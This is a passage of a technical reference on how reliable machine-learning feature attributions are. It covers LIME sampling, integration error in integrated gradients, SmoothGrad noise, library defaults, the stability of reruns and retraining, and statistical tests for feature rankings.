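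The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists many other variants that change the sampling or the surrogate. Stadler and colleagues replace random draws with an experimental design, which places samples where they are most informative for the regression. With one feature, the design uses two points on either side of the input, plus small random shifts. In a test with ten samples per run and 100 runs at each of 11 inputs, the designed samples gave a better local fit than LIME's for almost all the inputs. The test function was a smooth curve in one variable, so the result is weak evidence about models with dozens of features.

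Another option is DLIME, which avoids random sampling by fitting the surrogate to a cluster of real training rows near the input, so every run gives the same explanation. Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model poorly where training rows are scarce. Fixing LIME's random seed is a worse remedy, because it hides the noise without reducing it.

### What more samples do not change

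As with Shapley values, the reference value is part of the target, so changing it can change the attribution even without sampling noise. Tan and colleagues compared six references for images: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour of the removed region. The Jaccard index between the top-$k$ sets stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Some of that disagreement may still be noise, since their reruns with a single reference had an agreement of only about 0.4 at the narrow width. Separating noise from the effect of the reference requires running LIME several times with each reference and comparing the disagreement within references with the disagreement between them.

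Patel applied this kind of control to discretisation. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins of equal width or equal size, and measured how much the attribution for age changed. For KernelSHAP, the change exceeded the variation between reruns in all six conditions. For LIME, it did so in only two, and rerunning LIME disturbed the feature ranking more than the binning did. Without the reruns, all six LIME results could have looked like effects of discretisation. However, the control is strict, because Patel compared binned and original ages with the same random seed, which cancels some of the noise, while the reruns used different seeds. A change smaller than the rerun variation can therefore still be real.

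The kernel width needs the same check. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in width reversed the sign of 20 percent of LIME's coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit data. Coefficients near zero easily change sign between runs even at a fixed width, so the width alone may account for less than 20 percent.

The range of the draws can matter more than their number. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built a dataset with eight features. Three of them divide the cases into six groups, and different features decide the outcome within each group. They ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the three dividing features and missed the ones that mattered locally. When they reduced the range of the draws tenfold for one of these cases, LIME selected the correct three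 features. Increasing $n$ at the original range would only have made LIME select the wrong features more consistently.

The surrogate's $R^2$ does not reliably reveal such problems either. In Patel's experiment, it stayed almost constant while the attributions changed. A more direct check is to repeat the explanation at half and double the chosen width and with a second plausible reference, using several seeds for each. If a feature's sign or its place among the top features depends on one of these settings, the report should give that setting with the result.

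## Check the numerical error of gradient-based attributions

The numerical error in integrated gradients comes from replacing an integral with a finite sum. It involves no random draws, so rerunning the explanation can't reveal it. Adding up the attributions can expose the error, as can repeating the calculation with more steps.

For a given baseline, integrated gradients multiply each feature's change by the model's average gradient on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Software estimates that average from $m$ points:

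$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(p(t_k)\bigr),$$

where $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1. The budget here is $m$, the number of gradient evaluations.

Take the three-feature model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The gradient for feature 1 is the current value of feature 2, which is $t$, so its exact average is 0.5. A left-hand sum evaluates the gradient at the start of each step and gives

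$$\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{k}{m} = \frac{m-1}{2m}.$$

| Rule | Features 1 and 2, 10 steps | Features 1 and 2, 50 steps | Total, 10 steps | Total, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 1.98 |
| Right-hand | 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.1 | 2.02 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues published the right-hand sum with the method. The midpoint rule is exact here because the gradient changes linearly, so the errors in the two halves of each step cancel.

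### The completeness check

Exact integrated gradients sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The finite sum that approximates them, unlike KernelSHAP, doesn't force the total to match this change in output, so any gap between them is evidence of numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and increasing the number of steps $m$ if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5 percent, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

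However, the gap is the sum of the errors in the individual features, and these can cancel. For example, both features of $f(x) = x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$ have an exact attribution of 1 at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. A left-hand sum with ten steps gives 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to exactly 2. The check passes, yet the second feature ranks above the first although they are equal. A right-hand sum would reverse their order.

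*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap equals the error in integrating one function, the slope of the model's output along the path. A small gap therefore means that the software integrated the total accurately, but it may still have integrated individual features inaccurately.

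The check can also pass when the attributions explain the wrong comparison. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explained a language model's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, about its answers to fictional medical questions. The baseline was the same question without a decisive test result, but the baseline prompt had to be altered to line up with the full prompt token by token. In one case, the test result lowered the uncertainty by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 when measured from the altered baseline. The attributions matched the second figure to within 0.00002, so the check passed. Running the model on the baseline before and after the alteration revealed the problem.

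If the gap stays the same no matter how large $m$ gets, the cause is something other than step size, such as mixing up probabilities and raw scores, or jumps in the model's output, which gradients don't capture.

### Steep and flat parts of the path

A gradient that changes abruptly needs more steps. Suppose a model with one feature computes $\min(1, 30x)$, and the input is 1 with a zero baseline. The output reaches its maximum after a thirtieth of the path and then stays flat, or saturates. The exact attribution is 1. The midpoint rule gives:

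| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.94 |

With five or ten steps, no evaluation point falls on the steep part, so the feature appears irrelevant. With 160 steps, the error is still 6 percent.

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, give an approximate bound for the left-hand sum. If $g(t)$ is the quantity to integrate and $h_k$ the length of step $k$, the error is at most about

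$$\frac12\sum_k |g'(t_k)|\,h_k^2.$$

With $m$ equal steps, this bound is $1/(2m)$ times the average rate at which $g$ changes. In the three-feature example that rate is 1, so the bound at ten steps is 0.05, which equals the actual error.

Swain and Singhi measured the completeness gap, relative to the change in output, for the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 images. They also tried placing the integration points where gradients change fastest. With a black baseline, that was about a tenth of the way along the path, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise.

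| Steps | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Optimised steps | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

Doubling the number of equal steps reduced the gap more than optimising their positions did, at every step count that can be compared in the table. At 128 steps, optimisation made almost no difference, and the gap was still above 5 percent with or without it. Errors partly cancel in the sum, so the true errors were probably larger.

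Other results on step placement are mixed. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023), tightening the permitted gap from 0.02 to 0.005 increased the running time 3.3-fold with equal steps and 2.3- to 2.5-fold with unequal steps. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports only a minor benefit from unequal steps for ordinary integrated gradients.

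Saturation causes a second problem, which extra steps don't solve. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the output had completed 90 percent of its change. For Inception-v3, this happened after 28 percent of the path on average. The remaining 72 percent accounted for only a tenth of the change in output, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the first part, with positive and negative contributions mostly cancelling. The two parts also gave different patterns of attribution across the pixels, with a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same pattern.

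Much of a correctly computed attribution can therefore come from a region where the prediction hardly changes. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path. They also propose keeping only the part of the path before saturation, which scored better in their tests of faithfulness. Dropping the rest changes the quantity being estimated, because the path is one of the choices that Sarpong and Commey list as defining an attribution. Attributing the raw class score instead of the probability also changes that quantity, but it avoids the final softmax layer, which shrinks the gradient as the probability approaches 1.

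### Double the number of steps

Doubling $m$ and comparing each feature's attribution can expose errors that cancel in the sum. In the example with two equal features, going from ten to twenty steps changes the attributions from 0.9 and 1.1 to 0.95 and 1.05, although the gap is zero both times. When the error halves with each doubling, as it does here, the last change is about as large as the error that remains. With a left-hand sum, half of the new points are the same as the old ones, so the software can reuse their gradients.

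Doubling the number of steps can also fail to reveal an error. In the saturating example, five and ten steps both give an attribution of zero. The completeness check detects the error because the output changed by 1. Using both checks makes sense, though they could still miss errors when two features have steep stretches and opposite effects.

Correlating the two sets of attributions is a weak test because it ignores errors of scale. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, uses such correlations and found that they stabilised from four steps. At four steps, the attributions recovered a median of 96 percent of the change in output across 50 badly predicted points, but some gaps exceeded 5 percent. For one hurricane forecast, increasing the steps from four to 64 swapped two neighbouring features in the ranking and slightly changed the size of a few other attributions. Four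 steps suit an interactive display, and *GNN-VIEW* suggests eight if a graphics processor is available.

*Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applies a stricter criterion to each attribution. The change between step counts must not exceed 0.0001 electronvolts plus 5 percent of the attribution. The fixed amount keeps features with almost no effect from failing because of trivial changes.

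### How many steps recent studies needed

The number of steps needed depends heavily on the model. In the study of porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks, 95 percent of the completeness gaps for one network were below 3.65 percent at 256 steps and below 0.54 percent at 512. For a second network, the same limit fell from 1.52 percent to 0.53 percent. Even at 512 steps, a little under 1 percent of the first network's cases exceeded the 5 percent tolerance, so a small average gap doesn't show that every prediction meets it.

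Language models can need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 for it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which attributes an output to routes through a network, found gaps below 1 percent at eight steps on 1,012 images. It used 64 steps because the gap is a poor measure of the error in individual routes, and it compared the routes' values at 64 steps with their values at 512.

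If the gradient is smooth along the path, a better integration rule can reduce the error more than extra steps. Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses both the points and their weights so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly. The three-feature example needs only one point, the midpoint of the path. Feng and colleagues built a graph neural network entirely from polynomial operations to exploit this. With four blocks, the gradient along the path has degree at most 15, so eight points are enough. The measured gap fell to rounding error at eight points, while the trapezoidal and Simpson's rules still had visible errors with few points. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard graph neural network's on all five datasets.

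That guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary networks. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the raw score jumps between constant values along the path, and no polynomial fits a jump well. An exact method exists for such networks, but according to Swain and Singhi, it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models.

### SmoothGrad adds noise on purpose

The plain gradient at an input can change sharply between two images that look identical. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, therefore average it over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

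$$\hat M(x) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With unlimited draws, this gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of blur. So $\sigma$ helps define the quantity being estimated, while $n$ controls the sampling noise. For example, the gradient of $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$ is 0, but it is 1 at any noisy copy of the input that falls below 1.

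| Noise level $\sigma$ | Target | Standard error, 5 draws | Standard error, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.207 | 0.065 |

At $\sigma = 1$, an estimate from five draws is exactly zero in 42 percent of runs. Using ten times as many draws divides the standard error by about three but does not change which row's target is being estimated.

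Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input's range and saw little visible change beyond 50 draws. Both figures come from judging images by eye, so they don't guarantee a stable ranking of pixels. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that about 12.6 percent of noisy copies have values outside the valid range at a noise level of 20 percent. More draws don't remove the effect of these copies, because they are part of the average being estimated.

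SmoothGrad's values don't have to add up to a change in output, so there is no completeness check, but the spread over the noise draws gives a standard error. In Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, the `vargrad` option of *NoiseTunnel* returns the variance over draws. The standard error is the square root of this variance divided by the number of draws, $\sqrt{\mathrm{variance}/n}$. It is especially important for maps of absolute values, because noise no longer averages out once the sign is removed. A pixel with a true value of zero and a standard error of 0.05 has an absolute value of 0.04 on average.

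### Expected gradients

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients to avoid relying on a single baseline. The target is the average of integrated gradients over the background data. Each draw picks a random background row $x'$ and a random point $t$ on the path:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb E_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\right].$$

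For the three-feature model and the earlier background, in which only feature 1 varies, the target equals the Shapley values, $(0.25, 0.75, 1)$. One draw for feature 1 has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the standard error is 0.14 with five draws and 0.023 with 200.

Fifty draws use 50 gradients and give a standard error of 0.046. Five random rows with ten steps each also use 50 gradients, but the standard error would be 0.11 because only five rows are averaged. As with permutation sampling, using a new row for each draw is usually more efficient, but computing the full integral for each row makes errors easier to trace because each row has its own completeness gap.

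Achara and colleagues show that token rankings can be stable even when the attributions are numerically inaccurate. On four test questions with other prompts as baselines, the rankings from different numbers of draws had a median correlation of 0.995. But the attribution vectors differed by 16 percent, and their sum missed the change in output by 0.065, against a tolerance of 0.01. With an all-zero baseline, the rank correlation was 0.98 and the sum was off by 0.64. For one question they switched to full integrals over 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. They checked the error in the sum separately for each baseline so that positive and negative errors couldn't cancel in the average. On a larger model, rankings from 1,024 draws failed their agreement tests, so they had to average three such runs.

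A random baseline adds sampling noise to integrated gradients, even when each integral is accurate. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) therefore averages over 16 baselines of random pixels. If the baselines are independent, this cuts the standard deviation to a quarter of its value for a single baseline.

### Library defaults

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* and Seldon's *integrated gradients* (for the Alibi library) use the same default integration rule and number of steps. DEEL's *Integrated Gradients* (for the Xplique library) describes a trapezoidal rule. The defaults for the random methods differ far more.

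| Software | Method | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Integrated gradients | 50 steps, Gauss–Legendre |
| Alibi (Seldon) | Integrated gradients | 50 steps, Gauss–Legendre |
| SHAP | Expected gradients | 200 draws |
| Captum | Expected gradients (`GradientShap`) | 5 draws |
| Captum | SmoothGrad | 5 draws, $\sigma = 1$ |
| Xplique (DEEL) | SmoothGrad | 50 draws, $\sigma = 0.2$ |

Five draws are too few for almost any purpose. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Captum's default noise is also five to ten times the level that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, so the two SmoothGrad defaults estimate different quantities. Captum reports the completeness gap only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. SHAP has a `return_variances` option, but it is unclear from the documentation whether the variances are for single draws or for their average, so comparing several runs with different seeds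 is safer.

Numerical precision can also matter. In one calculation by Achara and colleagues, the 16-bit number format FP16 produced invalid values, while BF16, which covers a wider range, did not. They used 32-bit arithmetic for their final integrals.

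## Rerun the explanation and measure how much it changes

Running an explanation again with new random seeds shows how much of it is sampling noise, even when the exact values can't be computed. Researchers call agreement between these runs stability, but they also use that word for agreement between explanations of retrained models or of similar inputs.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Question |
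|---|---|---|
| Random draws inside the explainer | Model and input | How much of this explanation is sampling noise? |
| The trained model | Input and training method | Would a retrained model get the same explanation? |
| The input, slightly | Model | Do similar cases get similar explanations? |

Rerunning an explanation doesn't change the quantity being estimated, so if two runs give different attributions, at least one is wrong. Retraining the model or changing the input can change that quantity, so a different attribution may be correct even when the decision stays the same. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere.

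### How to rerun an explanation

Two runs of the explainer on the same saved model, with every seed fixed, should give identical attributions. If they differ, the seeds don't control all of the randomness. Changing one seed should then change the attributions, unless the method has nothing left to sample. This second check is needed because a seed with no effect makes any method look perfectly stable.

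The next step is to vary one source of randomness at a time. For a Shapley explainer, one set of runs draws new background rows with the coalitions fixed, and a second draws new coalitions with the background fixed. A third set, with both redrawn, measures the noise a user would get. In every run, the attributions plus the average prediction should add up to the same output. If the sum changes, the runs didn't explain the same prediction, but a constant sum doesn't show that the attributions are accurate.

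The last step is to compare all pairs of runs. Five runs give ten pairs, but these comparisons aren't independent, because a single unusual run appears in four of them.

Five runs per prediction are enough to estimate the average change over many predictions, but they give little information about any one of them. If each run has a 20 percent chance of returning an unusual top-k set, all five runs will still return the usual set about a third of the time. You need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a result that occurs in one run out of ten.

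### Three distances between runs

The $\ell_2$ distance measures how far the numbers moved:

$$D_{\ell_2}(\phi, \phi') = \sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}.$$

For two independent runs of the same explanation, the mean squared Euclidean distance between their attribution vectors is twice the sum of the variances of the individual attributions. With ten features and a standard error of 0.01 for each attribution, two runs are typically about 0.045 apart.

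The top-k Jaccard distance compares only the sets of top-k features. It is one minus the Jaccard index used in the S-LIME tests, which is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number of distinct features in both sets combined. For $k = 3$ the distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, for sets that differ in zero, one, two or three features.

Rank-biased overlap also takes the order into account. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the first $\ell$ places of both rankings have in common. The version that Hwang and colleagues use for $d$ features is

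$$S = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1} A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \tfrac1d,$$

and the distance is $1 - S$. The weights $p^{\ell-1}$ shrink down the list, so a change near the top counts for more.

These distances can disagree sharply. Here are three runs for a prediction with four features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
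| Run B | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Run C | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

| Comparison | $\ell_2$ | Top-3 Jaccard | $1 - S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0014 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| A and C | 0.141 | 0 | 0.25 |

Between runs A and B, two attributions change by only 0.001, but feature 4 replaces feature 3 in the top three. Between runs A and C, the attributions change a hundred times as much and the leading feature changes, but the top three contain the same features. It makes sense to report the $\ell_2$ distance, the Jaccard distance between the sets of top features (using as many features as readers will see), and how often the leading feature changes.

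### Five runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues carried out the largest test of this kind described here. They used four datasets, including ten-feature credit data from the Give Me Some Credit competition. The last column of the table shows how often two runs gave different top-3 sets for a transformer network, with random background rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Predictions explained | Different top-3 sets |
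|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 988 | 16 | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 79 | 30% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 49% |

They also tested decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and a simpler neural network. For each prediction, they ran the explanation five times, with 100 background rows and a different background seed each time. They chose the rows at random, by kernel thinning, by K-means, or in equal shares from five ranges of predicted probability.

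To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with distances between randomly generated attributions. For $\ell_2$, they divided a total of $T = 0.4$ at random among the features, with a leading group of features receiving most of it on average. The reference distance is

$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1 - \sum_i m_i^2\Bigr)},$$

where $m_i$ is feature $i$'s average share of the total and a larger $\kappa$ means less random variation. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which shuffles a shared order. A ranking with $m$ pairs of features in the wrong order has a probability proportional to $q^m$, with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold for each distance was the lowest reference value over a range of settings.

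On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the share of comparisons above the $\ell_2$ threshold rounded to 0 percent for every model. The share above the top-3 threshold ranged from 10 to 65 percent across the models and the three row-selection methods other than K-means. Hwang and colleagues conclude that $\ell_2$ can hide changes that matter to readers.

The conclusion is right, as the small example above shows, but the thresholds exaggerate the contrast. For ten features, the lowest $\ell_2$ threshold is 0.125. Attributions from random backgrounds were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from those with the full background, so two runs would have to differ by far more than that to exceed the threshold. The top-3 threshold is below 0.5, the smallest possible nonzero distance, so any change in the set exceeds it.

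Runs can also exceed the top-3 threshold while disagreeing less than random rankings do. At $q = 0.3$, two rankings from the Mallows model have different top-3 sets about 57 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the transformer. The thresholds depend on the random models and their settings, and Hwang and colleagues present them as reference points, not significance tests. The plain frequencies in the table of datasets are easier to interpret.

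### Leading features and confident predictions

On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature often changed between runs, though many of these changes could be harmless swaps between the third and fourth features. For the transformer, 42.9 percent of run pairs disagreed about the leading feature, and 67.7 percent of people had at least two different leading features in their five runs. On the German credit data, the figures were only 4.4 and 8.1 percent. The share of people with any change grows with the number of runs, so the pairwise share is better for comparing studies.

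A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. Attributions generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, rankings for several models varied more for the confident predictions. One likely reason is that only 6.7 percent of people in the dataset had serious payment problems. If the average prediction is also about 0.067, the attributions for a prediction of 0.03 must sum to about −0.04, so many of them may be small and too close together to rank consistently.

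The refused loan at the start of this reference was also a confident prediction, with a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk. Five runs gave these results:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
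| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No two runs had the same set of top three features, and no feature was in the top three in four or more runs. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features were in the top three in four or more runs. A table like this is a good way to report repeated runs because it shows the attributions' sizes as well as their ranks.

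A further limitation is that the variation between runs on the German credit dataset mixes coalition noise with background noise. With 16 features, KernelSHAP had to sample coalitions, and the coalition seed had no effect on those draws. The other three datasets have at most ten features, so the budget covered every coalition.

Runs disagreed much more on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where the software kept only ten features per explanation, as SHAP's kernel explainer now does by default. Two runs had different sets of top three features in 78 to 84 percent of comparisons, and typically shared only about five of their ten selected features.

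Repeating explanations for a whole test set can take a long time. One run over the 9,000 people in the Give Me Some Credit test set took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that rate, five runs for one disputed decision would take less than a minute.

### K-means runs agree with each other but not with the full background

K-means gave the most consistent attributions of the four methods, but they were far from those for the full background. On Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 percent of the K-means explanations, depending on the model, had a different set of top three features from the full-background explanation. For the decision tree, the set differed in 89 percent of explanations with K-means, 16 percent with kernel thinning and 6 percent with random rows.

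The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison, because for some of the neural networks part of the distance may come from a difference in the model rather than the background. For those networks, the sum of the attributions and the average prediction differed between the reference run and the other runs by as much as 0.216 on these data.

Reruns alone would have made K-means look like the best method. Adding one slow run for a few predictions, using the full background or at least a much larger one than in the reruns, would reveal the problem.

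### Retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by changing the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining usually mattered more than explainer noise on their two small datasets, and explainer noise mattered more on the two large ones. This balance depends on the number of background rows, because adding rows reduces only the explainer noise.

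Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran a similar comparison on breast-cancer data with 30 features. They ranked the features by mean absolute attribution and called a pair unstable if its order flipped in more than 10 percent of runs. When they explained one neural network 20 times with new sets of 50 background rows, 11 percent of the 435 pairs were unstable, which fell to 4 percent with 200 rows. When they trained 20 networks, 87 percent were unstable.

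The last figure probably overstates the effect of retraining, because the test cases generally changed with the seed too. For boosted trees, keeping the test cases fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. Averaging over many predictions can hide explainer noise that would matter for a single person.

Correlated features are a major cause of these flips. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between boosted-tree models. A model can use either one and predict about equally well. But another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2 percent of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In a loan simulation with five correlated types of income, 43 percent of refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

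Changing the training seed doesn't always change the model. Without random subsampling, all 50 boosted-tree models were identical whatever the seed, but training on different subsets of the data still produced 45 unstable pairs. A scientist checking whether a finding would replicate should therefore resample the training data as well as change the seed.

Averaging attributions over several models makes the ranking more stable, but the average describes the training method rather than the deployed model. A stable ranking can also require many models. The ranking of the two tumour measurements still flipped in 30 percent of comparisons between averages over 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so they were probably comparing the same average with itself.

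Studies of retraining measure agreement in different ways. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a classifier to tell which of two models an attribution came from. They defined consistency as $1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, so an accuracy of 97.5 percent gives a consistency of 5 percent. They found a consistency of about 33 percent for deep networks and 94 percent for kernel methods. A small systematic difference could be enough to tell two models apart, so low consistency doesn't necessarily mean that the top features changed. The result of Black and colleagues is easier to interpret. On German credit data, networks with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

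Switching to another type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 datasets to compare the feature rankings of models that predicted the same label. The rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35 percent of comparisons, and tree-based and linear models agreed less with each other than with models of their own type. Models that predict the same label can still give different probabilities, which may account for part of the disagreement.

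### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring how fast an attribution changes near an input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the neighbourhood. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compared only real cases that were close together. They also stress that no single value is ideal.

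Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a related measure called max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|.$$

For the same neighbourhood, it is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz estimate.

A high value of either measure can mean that the explanation is unreliable or that the model itself behaves differently at nearby inputs. Suppose a model returns $x_2$ when $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_3$ otherwise. It returns 1 for both $(0.001, 1, 1)$ and $(-0.001, 1, 1)$. The gradient is $(0, 1, 0)$ at the first input and $(0, 0, 1)$ at the second, and both are correct because the model uses a different feature on each side of $x_1 = 0$. The gradients are 1.41 apart and the inputs only 0.002 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio is 707. The ratio grows without limit as the inputs get closer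 to that boundary, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.41.

Sampling noise can also inflate both measures. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.01, comparing inputs 0.001 apart gives a Lipschitz ratio of about 10 even when the exact attributions are identical. Taking the maximum over many comparisons makes this worse. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and other perturbation-based methods were less stable than gradient-based ones, but some of the difference may have come from sampling noise. Rerunning the original input with new seeds measures this noise, and using the same seed for both inputs removes much of it.

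In practice, researchers estimate the maximum from a small random sample. *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten draws that shift each feature by up to 0.02, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 draws with shifts of 0.01 to 0.05. *FRInGe* also scales every attribution to length 1 and divides by the size of the shift, so its "max sensitivity" is closer to a Lipschitz estimate. Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable. Adding draws can raise the estimated maximum but never lower it, and even a large sample may miss the shift that changes the explanation most when there are many features.

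A low score isn't enough, because an explanation that returns the same numbers for every input scores a perfect zero. Some smoothing can still help. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23, and the smoothed attributions also predicted the effect of larger changes to the image more accurately. Sarpong and Commey note that smoothing trades a description of the model at one point for a description of its average behaviour nearby.

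Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that explanations should change where the model's behaviour changes. They divide the relative change in the attribution by the change in the model's output or a network's internal activations. The output version would still penalise the switching model above, because its output stays the same. The activation version could detect the switch if the model were a network that used different neurons on each side. Both versions divide each feature's change by its original attribution, so features with attributions near zero can dominate the score. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) instead compares explanations only between inputs that the model treats as similar.

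How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging the switching model needs to see the attribution jump at $x_1 = 0$. A researcher studying the process that produced the data may have good reason to smooth out the jump, since it could be a quirk of one trained model.

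## Decide which ranks of a feature list can be reported

A list of precise attributions can still have an uncertain order. Suppose a lender explains a refused loan and gets these estimates, each with a standard error of 0.01:

| Income | Debt | Age | Job tenure | Savings | Loan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The estimated attributions for age and job tenure differ by 0.01. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.014, so another run could easily swap their ranks. Enough samples would determine their order if the true attributions differ, but no number of samples could rank features 1 and 2 in the three-feature example, because their true attributions are exactly equal.

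An ordinary significance test gives too many false positives when we use the same estimates to choose which feature to test as the larger one. Suppose two features have equal attributions, and we run a one-sided test at the 5 percent level of whether the one with the higher estimate is really larger. The test passes whenever the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.645 standard errors. This happens 10 percent of the time, because either feature could have the higher estimate.

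### Test the leader against every rival

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses a test that accounts for this selection. The test assumes that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. With large samples, the normal approximation is usually good and the estimated variances are close enough to the true ones, but independence is harder to justify.

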